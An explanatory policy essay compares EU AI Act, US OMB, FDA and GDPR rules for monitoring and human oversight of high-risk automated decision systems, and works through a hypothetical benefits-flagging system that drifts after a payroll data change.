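Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to the regulation, the main reasons were delays in the technical standards that companies would follow to show compliance and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the law.

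The Commission has also yet to publish its guidance on monitoring. It has until 2 September 2027 to issue advice and a template for the provider's monitoring plan, which leaves providers three months to use the template before the first deadline. The template will be voluntary, because the amendment removed the Commission's power to impose one. Providers can therefore fit their plans to their own systems, but regulators will find the plans harder to compare.

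Articles 72 and 73 are outside the postponed chapters, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026 to certain Annex I products. But the amendment postponed Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, so it is doubtful whether a provider can yet have a high-risk system to monitor.

Private companies can keep using a high-risk system from before the deadline without meeting these duties, unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. If a provider lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling more units of the same design.

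This exemption suits a machine whose behaviour depends only on its design. But a credit score can become less accurate as its applicants change, even if the software stays the same. A lender could run such a score for years without coming under the Act. If retraining counted as a significant change, the lender would also have a reason to delay correcting the score.

### What US federal agencies have to do

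The American memorandum already applies. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact AI followed minimum practices. Before using a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. If the supplier won't share the code or the model, the agency can test the system by sending it queries and examining the answers.

The impact assessment must compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing process, a comparison Amsterdam's pilot lacked. It must also cover the quality of the data, possible effects on civil rights, and a timetable for reassessment. An employee who did not help develop the system reviews the document, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

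Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for unforeseen circumstances and for changes in the system, its data or the context of its use. It must train operators, provide suitable human oversight and let users and the public give feedback. People harmed by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal.

Several of these duties come with qualifications. OMB requires periodic testing and human review "where feasible", appeals "when appropriate" and a fail-safe "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". The qualification on fail-safes is the most worrying, since an agency that has never had a fallback could cite it as a reason not to create one.

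Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must let people opt in or out when possible, and follow the minimum practices where practicable. The memorandum doesn't define "limited" or require the agency to decide beforehand what result would end the pilot. The exemption can therefore cover a staged release as easily as a real experiment.

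The chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to give written reasons, report to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that the waiver is still justified. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the waiver process and most of the other safeguards carry over from the Biden administration's memorandum.

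An agency that does not follow the minimum practices must safely discontinue the AI function. If a system complies with them but performs badly, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until the problem is fixed, and must end its use if it can't reduce the risk properly. In principle, therefore, an agency must stop using a system at once if it lacks an impact assessment, even if it works well, but may keep using a poorly performing system with complete paperwork for as long as the agency considers its performance "appropriate".

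Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and summaries of their waivers, or state that they have none. They must also publish any decision that a use on the presumed list is not high-impact. Outsiders can use these records to count exemptions, but the records are weak evidence of how well agencies monitor. An agency may have no waivers because it followed every practice or because it never checked whether it did. To tell the difference, an auditor would need the monitoring results and a record of how staff responded to them.

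OMB can also easily replace the memorandum, as it did the previous one after about a year. OMB notes that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a breach would need another law to sue under.

### Approving updates before anyone writes them

Makers of medical device software usually have to apply to the FDA again before they significantly change it. That discourages them from retraining a model when the patients it is used on have changed. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release updates within those limits without another application.

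*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) traces the FDA's approach to changes specified in advance, from a discussion paper in 2019 to guidance in August 2025. The AI Act similarly allows changes that the provider specified in advance. The paper notes that it remains unclear which other changes require a new assessment under the Act, and that both frameworks leave open basic matters such as which measure should trigger an update or a rollback, and at what value.

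The researchers built software to show what a working plan might contain. It judges each retrained model and, separately, the version already in use. When they tried it on a public sepsis dataset, it rejected any new model with a sensitivity below 65%, and sent a model to clinicians if its sensitivity was below 66% or more than 1.5 percentage points below a fixed reference of 72.3%.

One retrained model had a sensitivity of 70.2%, so it went to clinicians for review. The next had a sensitivity of 69.7%, further below the reference, yet the software approved it. A regulator would want to understand such a result before approving an update plan, because the FDA would not review the individual updates.

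In the last round, the researchers deliberately corrupted the data. The new model's sensitivity fell to 42.8%, and the software rejected it but also raised an alarm about the version already in use. A hospital in that position could not install the new version or keep using the current one, and would need a fallback that did not depend on either.

The researchers also tested the software on a real change of hospital. With batches of 500 patients, it flagged every batch from the second hospital and none of the 100 batches from the first. By the 3/n rule, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3% per batch, and possibly higher, because the batches were repeated samples from the same patients. The test compares inputs, so it detects data shift but not concept shift.

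A change plan controls updates, but it doesn't ensure that anyone notices when a model needs one. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning. Their makers must report harmful events and some malfunctions, but not a gradual loss of accuracy. Babic and colleagues reviewed 943 reports on 823 such devices and found the reporting system "insufficient" for judging their safety and effectiveness, according to Afdideh and colleagues. If the health score had been a regulated device, it could have misranked patients for years without producing a report.

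The FDA has acknowledged the gap. In September 2025 it issued a request for public comment, which imposes no duties, on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including what should trigger a response when performance falls.

### The right to a person who can change the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. If national law permits it, as is likely for benefits decisions, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

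An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every output. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

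The right applies to one case at a time. It could have helped an Australian whose payment the software had cancelled, but not the patients whom the health score ranked too low, because they had no refusal to contest.

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor turned its earlier research on oversight into the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist is a self-assessment for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. It is more specific than the AI Act about working conditions, and includes a maximum workload for each shift, breaks after demanding decisions, and authority for operators to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Under the checklist, an organisation should record and analyse every override, check a fixed share of its decision logs (10%, for example) and test how well its operators decide without the software.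 It should also review its oversight procedures when the software changes, because the operators' training may be out of date.

EDPS also holds that a system is badly designed if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and that the organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks. This is a good rule for a system that is supposed to be right almost every time, because reviewers miss errors and sometimes add their own.

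The rule fits less well where the software supplies only part of the evidence. Allegheny County's staff declined to investigate 34% of the families the software had labelled for mandatory investigation. Some of this apparently frequent intervention was a sign that the staff were doing their job, because they had heard the caller's allegation and the software hadn't.

The rule could also give managers a reason to discourage overrides, because a low override rate would make a system look fit for use. An organisation can guard against this by counting the errors that reviewers miss as well as the outputs they change. The checklist includes both measures but sets no limit for either.

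### One benefits system under two sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a machine-learning system that flags housing support claims for investigation before they are paid. A city in the EU and a US federal agency both start using it in January 2028. Each receives 4,000 claims a month, and the system flags 400 of them. Investigators normally find nothing wrong with 220 of those 400, or 55%.

Before launch, the city must register its use of the system and assess the effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe who will oversee the system and how people can complain, and the city must send the results to the regulator. The American agency also prepares an impact assessment, but a colleague from another office can review it.

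The agency could also call the first six months a pilot, which would exempt it from the minimum practices. The city has no such option for a product already on the market, so its duties apply from the first day. The AI Act allows providers to test unreleased systems in real conditions, but they need a plan that the regulator has approved and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent.

In June, a change in the payroll data makes seasonal workers appear to have undeclared income. Investigators now find nothing wrong with 268 of the 400 people flagged, or 67%. With the usual formula for a control chart, the upper limit is

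0.55 + 3 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) = 0.625

so the month's figure is well outside ordinary variation. Neither set of rules requires a control chart or gives a figure at which to act, a gap that experts at NIST's workshops had also complained about. Each office has to choose its own limit.

The city knows that the system is delaying payments to many people who have done nothing wrong, and that most of them belong to one group. It therefore has strong reason to think the system may be infringing their rights, and must suspend it and inform the company and the regulator. The company can then check whether its other customers receive the same payroll data.

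The American agency must act to reduce the harm and have a plan for stopping the system if performance is not "appropriate". But it could decide that having 67% of investigations find nothing is tolerable while it waits for a repair, since the other third still find something. The memorandum does not require it to warn the company or an outside regulator, so other agencies could keep using a system with the same fault.

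A seasonal worker whose payment is late could ask the American agency for a human review. In the city, Article 22 would clearly apply if the flag alone delayed the payment. If an official decided on each delay, the worker would have to show that the official relied heavily on the flag.

If the city ignored its duty to suspend, the regulator could order it to stop using the system. Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook* gives the maximum fine for breaking Article 26 as €15 million or 3% of global turnover, but each EU country decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies. The American agency would face no fine. It would have to stop using the system if it had not been monitoring its use, but if it had monitored the system and made a poor decision, OMB could do little more than ask for an explanation.

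The result also depends on when the system is installed and who runs the programme. If the city had installed the same system in November 2027, it would not have had to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties until August 2030. The memorandum doesn't cover American states, which run many benefits, including unemployment insurance.

### Cost, paperwork and blame

Businesses and governments object most often to the cost. The European Union accepted part of this objection in 2026, when it found that complying with the AI Act was more burdensome than expected. It also amended the Act to weaken a general duty to train staff, so organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. However, the amendment gives no figure for the cost of monitoring or oversight. It attributes much of the burden to standards and authorities not being ready on time,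 which is a better reason to postpone the duties than to remove them.

Finding faults late is expensive too. The Australian government saved about $1.4 million through 985 unlawful cancellations and later set aside $44 million to repair the system, although the repairs cover many other faults, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Having a lawyer compare one automated rule with the amended Act would have cost very little.

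The objection about paperwork has more evidence behind it. DLA Piper warns that organisations can cite human review as evidence of control even when reviewers have little time, information or authority. Something similar happened in Australia, where the software passed real checks against outdated business rules.

Documents are more useful when outsiders can read them. Because Amsterdam had measured bias in its model, kept the results and shared them, journalists could show that the bias had reversed. In Los Angeles, conflicting records of patrol hours made it hard for the inspector general to judge PredPol. The AI Act's public register and the American inventories should help outsiders find systems to question, although neither has to include monitoring results.

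The third objection is that these duties make front-line staff responsible for faults they can't control. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert named Walter complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea". Poland's employment advisers are an example of the danger, because they could overrule their software but had little support for doing so.

The rules are meant to prevent this. Article 26 places the duty on the organisation, which must give overseers authority and support, and the EDPS wants failures to lead to a review of the whole system, "not scapegoating". The American memorandum is less consistent. It bars the chief AI officer from delegating waivers but directs agencies to let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level". A junior manager who signs for a system may not be able to change its budget, its supplier or the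 number of people reviewing its output.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises a proposal for "institutional oversight" by Ben Green, whose critique of human oversight EDPS also cites. Under his proposal, an agency must justify and evaluate a system, then submit it to democratic review and approval before using it. This would have changed the order of events in Amsterdam, where elected councillors learned of Smart Check only in the month officials planned to start the pilot. But prior approval would not have prevented a fault like the one in the payroll data, which did not exist until June, so the city would still need someone with the authority to stop the system.
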